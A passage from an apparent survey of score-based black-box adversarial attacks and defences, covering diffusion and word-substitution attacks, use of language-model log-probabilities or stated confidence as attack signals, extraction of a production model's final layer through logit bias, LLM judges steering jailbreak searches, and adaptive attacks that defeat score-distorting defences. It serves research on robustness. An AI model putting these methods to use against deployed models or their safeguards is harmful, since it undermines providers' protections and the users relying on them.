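MCG's query counts also leave out the preparation it required. Square Attack needs only the image and the target's scores, while MCG also needed a classifier with readable parameters, a large set of training images for a similar task, white-box perturbations of those images, and the target's answers from earlier attacks. MCG saved an average of 41 queries per untargeted attack on ResNet-18, which would be worth about six cents at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries. That hardly justifies training a generator to attack a few dozen images. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, TREMBA saved more than 11,000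 queries per image over NES, which would be worth about $17, so prior knowledge pays off after far fewer images.

### A diffusion model as the generator

An attacker can avoid training a generator by using one that already exists. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind ZOO, used the public model Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. The "score" in the title is the classifier's confidence score, not the gradient that diffusion researchers also call a score.

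Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent. The basic attack has four steps:

1. Compress the photograph and run the last 5 of 20 denoising steps in reverse, which gives a noisy latent that the model could turn back into the photograph.
2. Run a score-based attack on the latent. Decode each candidate into a picture, query the target with it, and favour changes that raise the probability of the strongest wrong class.
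3. Remove some of the noise with one denoising step, using a prompt that names the original class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all five denoising steps are done, attack the latent once more, and decode it.

The target's scores are used to push the image towards a wrong class, and each denoising step makes it look more natural again. The latent is attacked six times, with up to 60 queries per attack, for a maximum of 360 queries. Raising the limit to 120 queries per attack raises the maximum to 720.

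Chen and colleagues add two optional forms of guidance. Adaptive-target guidance spends one query per denoising step to find the strongest wrong class and adds a pull towards it:

e = e(∅) + w · [e(original) − e(∅)] + s · [e(wrong) − e(∅)]

Here e(·) is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise under a given prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, and w and s set how strongly the two classes count. Target-search guidance instead keeps the original prompt but slightly changes its numerical form, using up to 61 extra queries per step to find a change that helps the attack.

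They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of a reference set. A lower FID means a closer match. The table shows averages over the eleven targets. The four score-based rows use ZOsignSGD, a relative of NES, to search the latent. APA-GC and ACA are earlier diffusion attacks.

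| Attack | Feedback from the target | Queries, at most | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| ACA | None, transfer only | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-GC | None, transfer only | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| No extra guidance | Scores | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| No extra guidance | Scores | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Target-search guidance | Scores | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Adaptive-target guidance, s = 2.5 | Scores | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

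All of Chen and colleagues' own variants use scores. Adaptive-target guidance was the most effective, but it clearly reduced image quality because it can draw features of the wrong class into the picture. Target-search guidance did slightly worse than simply using a similar number of queries on the latent, though it helped some of the other search methods.

Most of the effect comes from searching the latent. On ResNet-50, that search alone reduced accuracy to 20.8%, while adaptive-target guidance alone left it at 85.2%. The results also depended heavily on the search method. With 720 queries, average accuracy fell to 70.8% with SimBA, 24.1% with Square Attack and 12.1% with ZOsignSGD. SimBA and Square Attack change one number or one patch at a time, which is probably too slow when each attack on the latent gets only 120 queries.

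The transfer attacks could not use queries, so they were at a disadvantage. Their figures are also averages over many substitutes, but an attacker with several substitutes could choose a better one or combine them.

The one label-only competitor, Latent-HSJA, moves along the target's decision boundary towards the original picture. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries, but only to 45.2% with 7,200. The attack was weaker with more queries because its pictures ended up closer to the original, right at the boundary, and many returned to the correct class when saving them as 8-bit images rounded their pixel values. Part of the score-based attack's lead is therefore due to rounding, which a label-only attacker might avoid by staying a little further from the boundary.

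### Attacks with and without a fixed budget

The diffusion attack's 720 queries are not directly comparable with the figures for Square Attack or MCG, because the attacks solve different problems. Square Attack and MCG have to keep every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. The diffusion attack limits the size of each change to the latent but sets no limit on the final pixels, so it could change a value from 0.40 to 0.70 if the picture still looked natural. This extra freedom may be the whole reason when it fools a classifier that Square Attack does not.

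The same freedom probably helps explain its success against adversarially trained classifiers. With 720 queries and no extra guidance, it reduced the average accuracy of four such models from 83.2% to 9.6%.

FID doesn't make the comparison fair either, because it tends to penalise the visible noise that budgeted attacks add, even when every pixel stays close to its original value. PI-FGSM, a transfer attack that alters pixels directly, has the worst FID in Chen and colleagues' main test, 94.0. FID is also calculated over a whole set of pictures, so it doesn't measure whether a particular photograph still shows its original class. If the diffusion model has redrawn a cat with enough of a dog's features, the answer "dog" may not be a mistake.

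A fair ranking would need a shared limit, such as counting the diffusion attack's successes only when the final picture is within Square Attack's budget. AdvFlow, an earlier attack, runs NES on the latent of another kind of generative model. It forces its pictures back within a pixel budget, so BlackboxBench can rank it alongside the others.

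## Text classifiers and language models

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly, the way ZOO changes a pixel by 0.0001. Every replacement is visible, and a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Spammers avoided this problem by adding words and leaving the sales pitch unchanged, but an attacker who wants a classifier to misclassify a particular text usually has to replace some of its words.

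Language software represents words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) considered shifting every word's embedding slightly, as image attacks shift pixels. They point out that readers would notice if every word were replaced by a word with a similar embedding, and that the sentences would look odd. The perturbation budget for text is therefore usually a cap on the share of words changed, a minimum similarity between the old and new wording, or both.

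### Ranking and replacing words

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses confidence scores twice, first to find the words that matter and then to choose their replacements:

1. Query the target with the original text and record the score of its class.
2. Delete each word in turn, query the target with the shortened text, and note how far the score falls.
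3. Rank the words by that drop, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "when".
4. For the top word, list up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Discard any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, according to a separate program that compares sentences.
5. Query the target with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop.
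6. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the score most and go back to step 4 with the next word.

The importance of word w_i in step 2 is

I_i = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w_i)

where F_Y is the score of the original class Y. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the amount by which the new class's score rose.

One of the film reviews in the tests reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target correctly labelled it negative. Suppose that the negative score was 0.90 and that deleting words had these effects:

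| Deleted word | Negative score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| "contrived" | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| "situations" | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| "totally" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "estranged" | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| "characters" | 0.89 | 0.01 |

TextFooler starts with "contrived". Replacing it with "engineered" might lower the score to 0.74. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" might then lower it to 0.58, and replacing "totally" with "fully" might lower it to 0.47, which would make the label positive. The scores are invented, but these three substitutions did fool the classifier.

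Jin and colleagues attacked several classifiers, including BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classification:

| Texts | Average length in words | BERT's accuracy before and after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0%; 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2%; 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0%; 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
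| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9%; 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The ranking takes one query per word, so for the short reviews it accounts for only about 20 of the 166 queries. Those queries are well worth making, because when Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead and changed the same share, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. That version still used scores to choose the substitutes, so the comparison understates what the scores contribute.

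Alzantot and colleagues had earlier used a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like those used on images. It keeps 60 altered versions of a text and rates each by the classifier's score for the desired class. It makes a new version by taking each word from one of two existing versions and then replacing one more word. The search fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of the reviews, while the same kind of word replacement without a pool of versions succeeded on 52%. On a second task, judging whether one short sentence follows from another, the genetic search succeeded on 70%. Those sentences averaged nine words, which left few to replace.

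Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran the genetic search and TextFooler's search against BERT with the same limits on substitutes. The genetic search succeeded on more of the short film reviews (95.0% against 91.1%) but needed far more queries (an average of 3,226 against 77). Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues attribute that to TextFooler's looser limits, because its search did slightly worse when the limits were the same.

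### Whether the meaning survived

These success rates mean little if the alterations change the review's meaning, so both teams checked this with volunteers. In the study by Jin and colleagues, human labels for the original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of the labels that 20 volunteers gave to altered reviews matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original, and their average rating was 2.23, where 1 means very similar and 4 very different. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, although 2.23 is close to the middle of the scale.

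Morris and colleagues objected to asking people whether two passages are similar, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" in a film review. BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

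Morris and colleagues then raised the required similarity until people agreed, on average, that the meaning stayed the same. They also added a grammar checker. With both changes, TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 85.0% to 13.9% on long ones.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) gave an even harsher estimate, that 96% to 99% of the successes of four attacks, including TextFooler, did not preserve the meaning. They showed online workers individual substitutions with a few words of context, and only 24% of TextFooler's averaged above "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance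 (0.24³). They averaged this chance over the number of words that real attacks changed to get the overall estimate.

That rule is too strict for deciding whether the classifier made a mistake. A review with one badly chosen word can still be plainly negative, and according to the volunteers' labels, most of the altered reviews kept their sentiment. But the criticism does show that the highest success rates depend on substitutions a careful reader would reject, so an attacker whose text must also get past people will succeed much less often.

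Later evidence supports this. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from nine attacks, and they recognised 60.3% of the adversarial ones as computer-altered. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a human check in which only 7% of one team's adversarial texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts targeted an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced more drastic changes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) avoids word replacement because of such problems and changes single characters instead. TextFooler nevertheless remains a common test of robustness, for example in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial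 Text* (2026) proposes another genetic search over synonyms.

### Token log-probabilities

A generative language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, as an image classifier does for its classes. Some providers let customers see the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs. For example, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.01 have log-probabilities of −0.36 and −4.61.

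If a developer asks a language model to label a review "positive" or "negative", the log-probabilities of those two tokens serve as confidence scores. TextFooler's search would work on them almost unchanged.

For longer answers the two differ, because a log-probability rates only the next token, given the text so far. The log-probability of a complete answer is the sum over its tokens:

log P(answer) = Σ_t log P(token_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

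The probability a language model gives an answer measures how likely the model is to write exactly those words, and is only weak evidence of whether the answer is true or acceptable. Suppose a model asked whether a film is worth seeing gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "Definitely" 0.35 and "No" 0.25. The top token has a probability of only 0.40, although the model is three times as likely to recommend the film as not. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) makes the same distinction between confidence in a word and certainty about the meaning of the whole text.

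Published work has used log-probabilities to guide the search for attacks on safety training, the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Log-probabilities are an imperfect guide there for the same reason. They can show that certain words have become more likely, but not whether the whole answer would be what the attacker wanted.

### What providers changed

The best-documented restriction on log-probabilities was a response to a different kind of attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the final layer of two OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into logits. Reconstructing it required complete lists of logits for many prompts, but the interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens.

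They obtained the rest through the logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both logarithms, so that amount cancels when the attacker compares them:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Here z is the original logit and y is the returned log-probability. If B is 20 and the returned values are −0.10 for token i and −2.40 for R, the logit of token i is 17.7 below that of R. Without the bias, the model is about 49 million times less likely to choose token i than R. An attack that needs the score of an unlisted answer, as ZOO did for "grand piano", could find it the same way.

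Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. At OpenAI, the logit bias no longer affects the log-probabilities that customers see. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and work out its logit from the bias required, but this takes more queries. The most efficient version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which reports the same weakness, suggests that OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency. Removing the logit bias would be more effective, but customers use it to block unwanted words.

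This does little to stop a score-based attack on a language model used as a classifier. The attacker needs only the ordinary log-probabilities of a few likely answers, and OpenAI's change did not remove those.

Access has become patchier since then. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure returned them for the five most likely tokens, xAI for the top eight, and the other providers for the top 20. OpenAI's own interface also returned the top 20 for GPT-4o, according to *Do Stop Me Now* (2025).

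*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities for Claude and that Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro. Access can also depend on the interface. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained log-probabilities directly from OpenAI, but obtained Gemini's through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, because Gemini's own interface did not provide them. These are researchers' reports about particular models, and a new release can make them out of date.

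Customers who can set a bias on a model's logits can recover those logits even when the log-probabilities are hidden. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding in floating-point arithmetic reveals the absolute size of the logits, whereas earlier methods recovered only the differences between them. Under their assumptions, an attacker who sees only the tokens the model chooses can recover a pair of logits in at most 52 queries. Their method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three open-source programs for running language models. The absolute size is of little use in a score-based attack, however, because the differences already determine the probabilities.

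### Asking the model how sure it is

When a model returns only text, an attacker can prompt it to rate its confidence. Formento and colleagues prompted two small open models for several guesses at a text's class and a confidence rating for each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest". They converted the ratings into points and used each class's share of the points as its confidence score. The attack then replaced up to five words with synonyms and kept the substitutions that lowered the current class's score.

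On film-review sentences, this attack changed Llama 3 8B's answer on 19.73% of the texts the model had classified correctly, compared with 9.73% for SSPAttack, a label-only method. A successful attack took an average of 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack. On yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, the success rate was 45.67%, compared with 29.67% for SSPAttack.

The attack did best on those questions, even though the stated confidence was much worse there at separating right answers from wrong ones. That weakness matters less to the attacker, who only needs the stated confidence to move in the right direction when the text changes. Llama 3 8B also answered only about 60% of the questions correctly before the attack, so many of its answers were probably easy to change.

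These attacks can still change a text's meaning. In one example, the description of a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women". The score for "negative" rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after the first substitution and to 0.78 after the second. Formento and colleagues counted an attack as successful if an automatic similarity check accepted the text, and this example suggests that such a check can accept large changes in meaning.

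### A second model as judge

An attacker can use a second language model as a judge to score a whole answer. After each change to the input, the judge rates how closely the target's reply matches what the attacker wants, and the attacker keeps the change if the rating rises. The rest of the search can work as it does with confidence scores.

Suppose an attacker wants a program that summarises film reviews to describe an unpopular film favourably. The judge rates how favourable each summary is from 1 to 10. The attacker edits one review, and the summary changes from "Most viewers disliked it", rated 2, to "Opinions were divided", rated 5. A log-probability does not measure how favourable a summary is.

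But the judge rates only the text, so its rating does not directly measure the target's confidence. If a change raises the target's probability of writing "divided" from 5% to 45% but "disliked" is still more likely, the target may write the same summary as before. The judge then has nothing new to rate, whereas a log-probability would have shown the increase. A reworded summary can also get a higher rating without being any more favourable, and a search that keeps the highest-rated of many replies will tend to collect the ones the judge overrates.

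Automatic judges differ widely in how many harmful answers they detect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with human verdicts on 596 answers from a safety benchmark. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the answers that people had considered harmful, while three general-purpose language models found between 6% and 65%. An attack guided by the worst of them would discard most of its successes, and a researcher who used it to count successes would think the target much safer than it is. Adding innocuous framing around an answer, without changing the harmful content, reversed the general-purpose models' verdicts at least 57% of the time.

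*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy varied greatly with the attack and the target. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, individual judges' scores did not consistently follow human ratings. Such noise affects a search more than a count of successes, because the search relies on small differences between ratings. An attacker can also mislead some judges without a search. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites "null models", which return the same output for every question yet achieve surprisingly high win rates on some benchmarks that use automatic judges.

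## Defences that alter the returned scores

Withholding log-probabilities makes a model harder to attack, but it also denies them to customers who have good uses for them. To avoid this trade-off, researchers working on image classifiers have designed defences that still return scores but alter them to mislead programs searching for adversarial examples. These defences leave the classifier itself unchanged, so it needs no retraining.

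### Hiding, rounding and adding noise

The simplest defence is to return only the label. LabSix's attack then needed a median of about 54 times as many queries as when the model also returned the top score.

Rounding the scores is a milder defence. In the cat example, a small change moved the scores from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. A service that rounds to one decimal place returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 both times, so the change appears to have no effect. The attacker can respond by making larger changes, or by adapting LabSix's label-only method and averaging the scores for many slightly noisy copies of the image. If the unrounded score is 0.66 and the noise is large enough, some copies return 0.7 and others 0.6, and the proportion of each changes with the unrounded score. The attacker can therefore still compare images, but each comparison takes more queries.

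Random Noise Defense, which Zeyu Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a little random noise to each image before the model classifies it, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time. Boundary Defense, from 2022, adds noise to the logits instead.

Suppose a change lowers the true margin by 0.02, while each returned margin has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an attacker who compares one query before the change with one after it gets the direction right 61% of the time. Averaging k queries of the same image divides the standard deviation by √k. With 25 queries on each side, it falls to 0.01 and the attacker is right 92% of the time. This takes 25 times as many queries, and halving the standard deviation again would take 100 queries on each side.

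In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) added this averaging to Square Attack and ran it against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Against the weaker setting of Random Noise Defense, the attack succeeded on 57% of the images with one query per proposal, 77% with five and 83% with ten. The average number of queries per success rose from 48 to 683 and then 1,829. NES hardly needed the added averaging because it already averages over noisy copies. In a separate test, it succeeded on 96% of the images against the same defence, compared with 99% against the undefended classifier.

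Noise also causes classification mistakes. Fu and colleagues applied Random Noise Defense to 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then mislabelled 26 of them with the weaker noise and 42 with the stronger.

### AAA and the reversed trend

Averaging removes random errors, but it does nothing to a distortion that is the same every time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, used such a distortion to make progress look like failure. (This is a different group from the ones behind ZOO and the diffusion attack.) Their defence, AAA, replaces the true margin loss L with

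D(L) = 2 · ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ + τ − L

Here L is the true margin, meaning the gap between the two highest logits, ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down, and τ is the interval length, set to 6. If the true margin is 5, the rounded-down term is zero and the returned margin is 6 − 5, or 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 4, the returned margin rises to 2. A random search therefore discards the change, and a gradient estimate points in the wrong direction.

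The trend is reversed only within each interval. When the true margin falls from 6.5 to 5.5, it crosses a multiple of 6 and the returned margin drops from 11.5 to 0.5. The returned margin is therefore never more than 6 away from the true one, and the label almost never changes.

AAA produces such scores by searching for logits with the required margin. The search also moves the top probability towards a calibrated value, one that matches how often the classifier is right at that level of confidence. With 100 steps per image, the search added about 14% to the running time on CIFAR-10.

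In the first tests of AAA, 2,500 queries of Square Attack cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.09% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With AAA, the classifier kept 80.59% accuracy, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained model and 49.15% for Random Noise Defense. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, AAA raised accuracy under attack from 9.25% to 62.51%.

But an attacker who knows about the reversal can simply keep the changes that raise the observed loss. When Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy after 100 queries was 57.31%, compared with 81.36% under the ordinary attack. They therefore designed a second version with a smooth wave, whose formula simplifies to

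D(L) = L + α · τ · sin(2πL/τ)

with α set to 0.7. The two versions distort the margin as follows:

| True margin | Returned by linear AAA | Returned by sine AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

With the sine version, an attacker who always lowers the observed loss gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, where the curve dips, and one who always raises it gets stuck near 1.7, where the curve peaks. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, neither a reversed search nor a search in both directions brought accuracy below 76% in 100 queries.

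An attacker can get past both by lowering the observed loss until progress stops at the dip, raising it until progress stops at the peak, then lowering it again until the label changes. Fu and colleagues switched direction after 23 failed proposals in a row. This reduced the accuracy under attack of RegNet-Y, an ImageNet classifier, from 61.7% to 41.5% when it was defended by sine AAA. Dashtbani and colleagues tested the same idea under the name Pendulum. On CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate against sine AAA from 45.80% to 81.42%, but also raised the average number of queries per success from 115 to 2,946.

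Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers would first have to identify the defence they face, which takes queries and effort. This is a fair point about attacks that depend on the defence's exact settings, but alternation doesn't depend on them. It is also only slightly less effective than the ordinary attack when there is no defence. On the undefended RegNet-Y, it left an accuracy of 6.9%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack, so an attacker could use it routinely.

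### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have this weakness, since each stretch of it misleads in only one direction. Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) breaks the curve into many short pieces that alternate between two branches. If r is the distance of the true margin above the last multiple of τ, the branches are

upper = ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ + hτ + (1 − h) · r

lower = ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ + hτ − h · r

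They set τ to 6 and h to 0.3, and switched branches every 0.12 of true margin. For a few neighbouring values, the defence gives:

| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | Upper | 5.37 |
| 5.00 | Lower | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | Upper | 5.23 |
| 4.70 | Lower | 0.39 |
| 4.60 | Upper | 5.02 |

An attacker at 5.10 accepts a change that lowers the true margin to 5.00, because the returned margin falls to 0.30. After that, every further improvement within the interval looks worse. If the attacker instead tries to raise the observed loss, it rises from 0.30 to 5.23, and from there 4.70 and 4.60 both look like steps in the wrong direction.

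Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on three ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 2,500 queries. Besides alternation, they tried accepting half of all worse proposals at random, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse proposals less often as the search goes on. The table gives RegNet-Y's accuracy under each attack when it is protected by the stronger setting of Random Noise Defense.

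| Search tactic | No defence | Random noise | Linear AAA | Sine AAA | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the observed loss | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Alternate | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accept half of worse proposals | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

DLD's lowest figure is 66.3%, well above the lowest for any other defence. The ranking was the same for the other two classifiers, where DLD's lowest figures were 60.9% and 81.4%. But the annealing attack that produced these figures is weak. It left RegNet-Y at 61.5% even with no defence, so DLD added less than five points. A better adaptive attack might do much more damage.

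An attacker who knows τ and h can undo the defence exactly, without extra queries, because the two branches never overlap within an interval. With these settings, a returned margin between 0 and 1.8 is from the lower branch and one between 1.8 and 6 is from the upper. A returned 0.30 therefore means a true margin of (1.8 − 0.30) / 0.3, or 5.00, and a returned 5.23 means (5.23 − 1.8) / 0.7, or 4.90. Fu and colleagues write that the attacker cannot tell the branches apart, but they tested only general search tactics. A real attacker would have to find out τ and h first, but could see from the returned margins where the jumps are, so it seems unwise to rely on those two numbers staying secret.

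They also prove a limit on the ordinary attack for a version of DLD that picks the branch at random. If the true margin starts at τ or above and no step changes it by more than s, the chance of success is at most p^⌊(τ−s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the chance of picking the upper branch. With p at one half and s at 0.5, this bound is 0.05%. In the experiment, the attack fooled RegNet-Y with randomised DLD on 23.1% of the images. The rate was probably higher than the bound because Square Attack's large patches can change the margin a lot in one step.

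An attacker can exploit the random version by repeating a query until it returns two different margins. This reveals the upper branch, which moves in the same direction as the true loss. If the two branches are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, though the paper gives five. Because of this weakness, Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues returned to randomness, but in a form that never changes the label. Their Random Logit Scaling (RLS) multiplies all the logits by the same random number m, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. In the cat example, the true margin between the top two probabilities is 0.50. An m of 0.5 lowers it to 0.24 and an m of 3 raises it to 0.95, so the attacker can't tell whether a change in the margin came from the picture or from m.

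They tested RLS on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier, with up to 10,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05. On ImageNet, RLS cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.55%, and to 48.52% when m ranged up to 1,000. SignHunter's rate fell from 100% to 21–24%. With twice the budget, however, Square Attack succeeded on 87% to 94% of the ImageNet images despite the defence.

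With the wider range, successful attacks on ImageNet took an average of only 14 queries. In most of these cases, the attack probably succeeded with its opening stripes and first few patches, which change the picture so much that they need little guidance from the scores.

Averaging works against RLS, but less well than against noise. The table gives Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of queries per proposal. The first three rows come from a test with 2,000 images and the last three from a separate test with 1,000.

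| Queries per proposal | Random noise | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.76% | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 77.36% | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 10 | 82.70% | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 96.97% | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 50 | 92.79% | 72.20% | 70.13% |
| 100 | 83.69% | 74.07% | 73.24% |

The rates against noise fall again at 100 queries per proposal, probably because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 proposals. The paper's main comparison stops at ten queries per proposal, where the wider range of m still looks very strong.

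There should also be a much cheaper way to remove m. Scaling multiplies every gap between logits by the same number, so the ratio of two gaps doesn't change:

[m·z_1 − m·z_2] / [m·z_1 − m·z_3] = (z_1 − z_2) / (z_1 − z_3)

For the cat photograph, this ratio is 0.64 for any value of m. The small change to the picture lowers it to 0.59, and it reaches zero when the scores for "dog" and "cat" are equal. An attacker who sees three precise scores can therefore track progress with one query per proposal. If the service returns probabilities, the differences between their logarithms work equally well, unless m is so large that the probabilities round to one and zero. The adaptive attack in Dashtbani and colleagues' paper only averages, so we can learn little about this attack from their results.

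### Gradient Confusion Defense

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes the newest of these defences, Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which uses the classifier's own gradients to choose misleading scores. GCD is designed to return scores whose margin decreases in a different direction in pixel space from the true margin.

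Write a for the gradient of the true margin with respect to the logits, b for that of the returned margin, and J for the table of how much each logit changes with each pixel value. The chain rule turns these into gradients with respect to the image, J·a and J·b. Their overlap is

(J·a) · (J·b) = b · (JᵀJ·a)

For a given length of b, this is lowest when b points along −JᵀJ·a. For each query, the defence therefore works as follows:

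1. Compute J and a for the submitted image.
2. Calculate the ideal misleading direction, −JᵀJ·a.
3. Search for probabilities close to the true ones whose margin has a gradient as near as possible to that direction.
4. If the top class has changed, adjust the scores so that the original label wins.

The derivation assumes that scores close to the true ones also change with the pixels in nearly the same way. AAA is a counterexample, since its returned margin stays near the true one but slopes the opposite way. The defence also cannot achieve the ideal direction, because b is positive for the top class and negative for the runner-up, as a is, no matter how the defence spreads the probabilities.

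The angle between the returned and true gradients may explain why the measured effect falls short of a reversal. Following the returned gradient would set the attack back only if that angle exceeded 90°. It averaged 25° to 28° over ten Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10, and the averages for ten ImageNet pictures ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. According to Javeri and colleagues' theory, the chance that the returned scores are wrong about whether a very small random step helps the attack is at least the angle divided by 180°, ignoring a correction for step size. At 27° that is at least 15%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their other theorem, on gradient estimation, guarantees a slower attack if the gradients' overlap is negative, meaning an angle above 90°, but none of these averages is that large.

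GCD nevertheless did well in the experiments, which limited each attack to 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, it reduced Square Attack's success rate with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 from 99.38% to 30.71%, while sine AAA reduced it to 43.41% and RLS to 47.31%. GCD also reduced SignHunter's success rate from 98.97% to 14.53%. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, GCD was weaker than AAA. Square Attack succeeded 33.83% of the time against GCD and 26.74% against AAA.

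The adaptive tests on that transformer are less convincing:

| Defence | Averaging ten queries | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| RLS | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| GCD | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

The ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.83% of the images against GCD, although Javeri and colleagues present the last column as the worst case. Neither adaptive attack suited the defence. GCD returns the same scores whenever it receives the same image, so averaging ten queries reveals no more than making one, and Pendulum exploits the shape of AAA's wave. An attack built around GCD's rule for choosing scores would be a better test.

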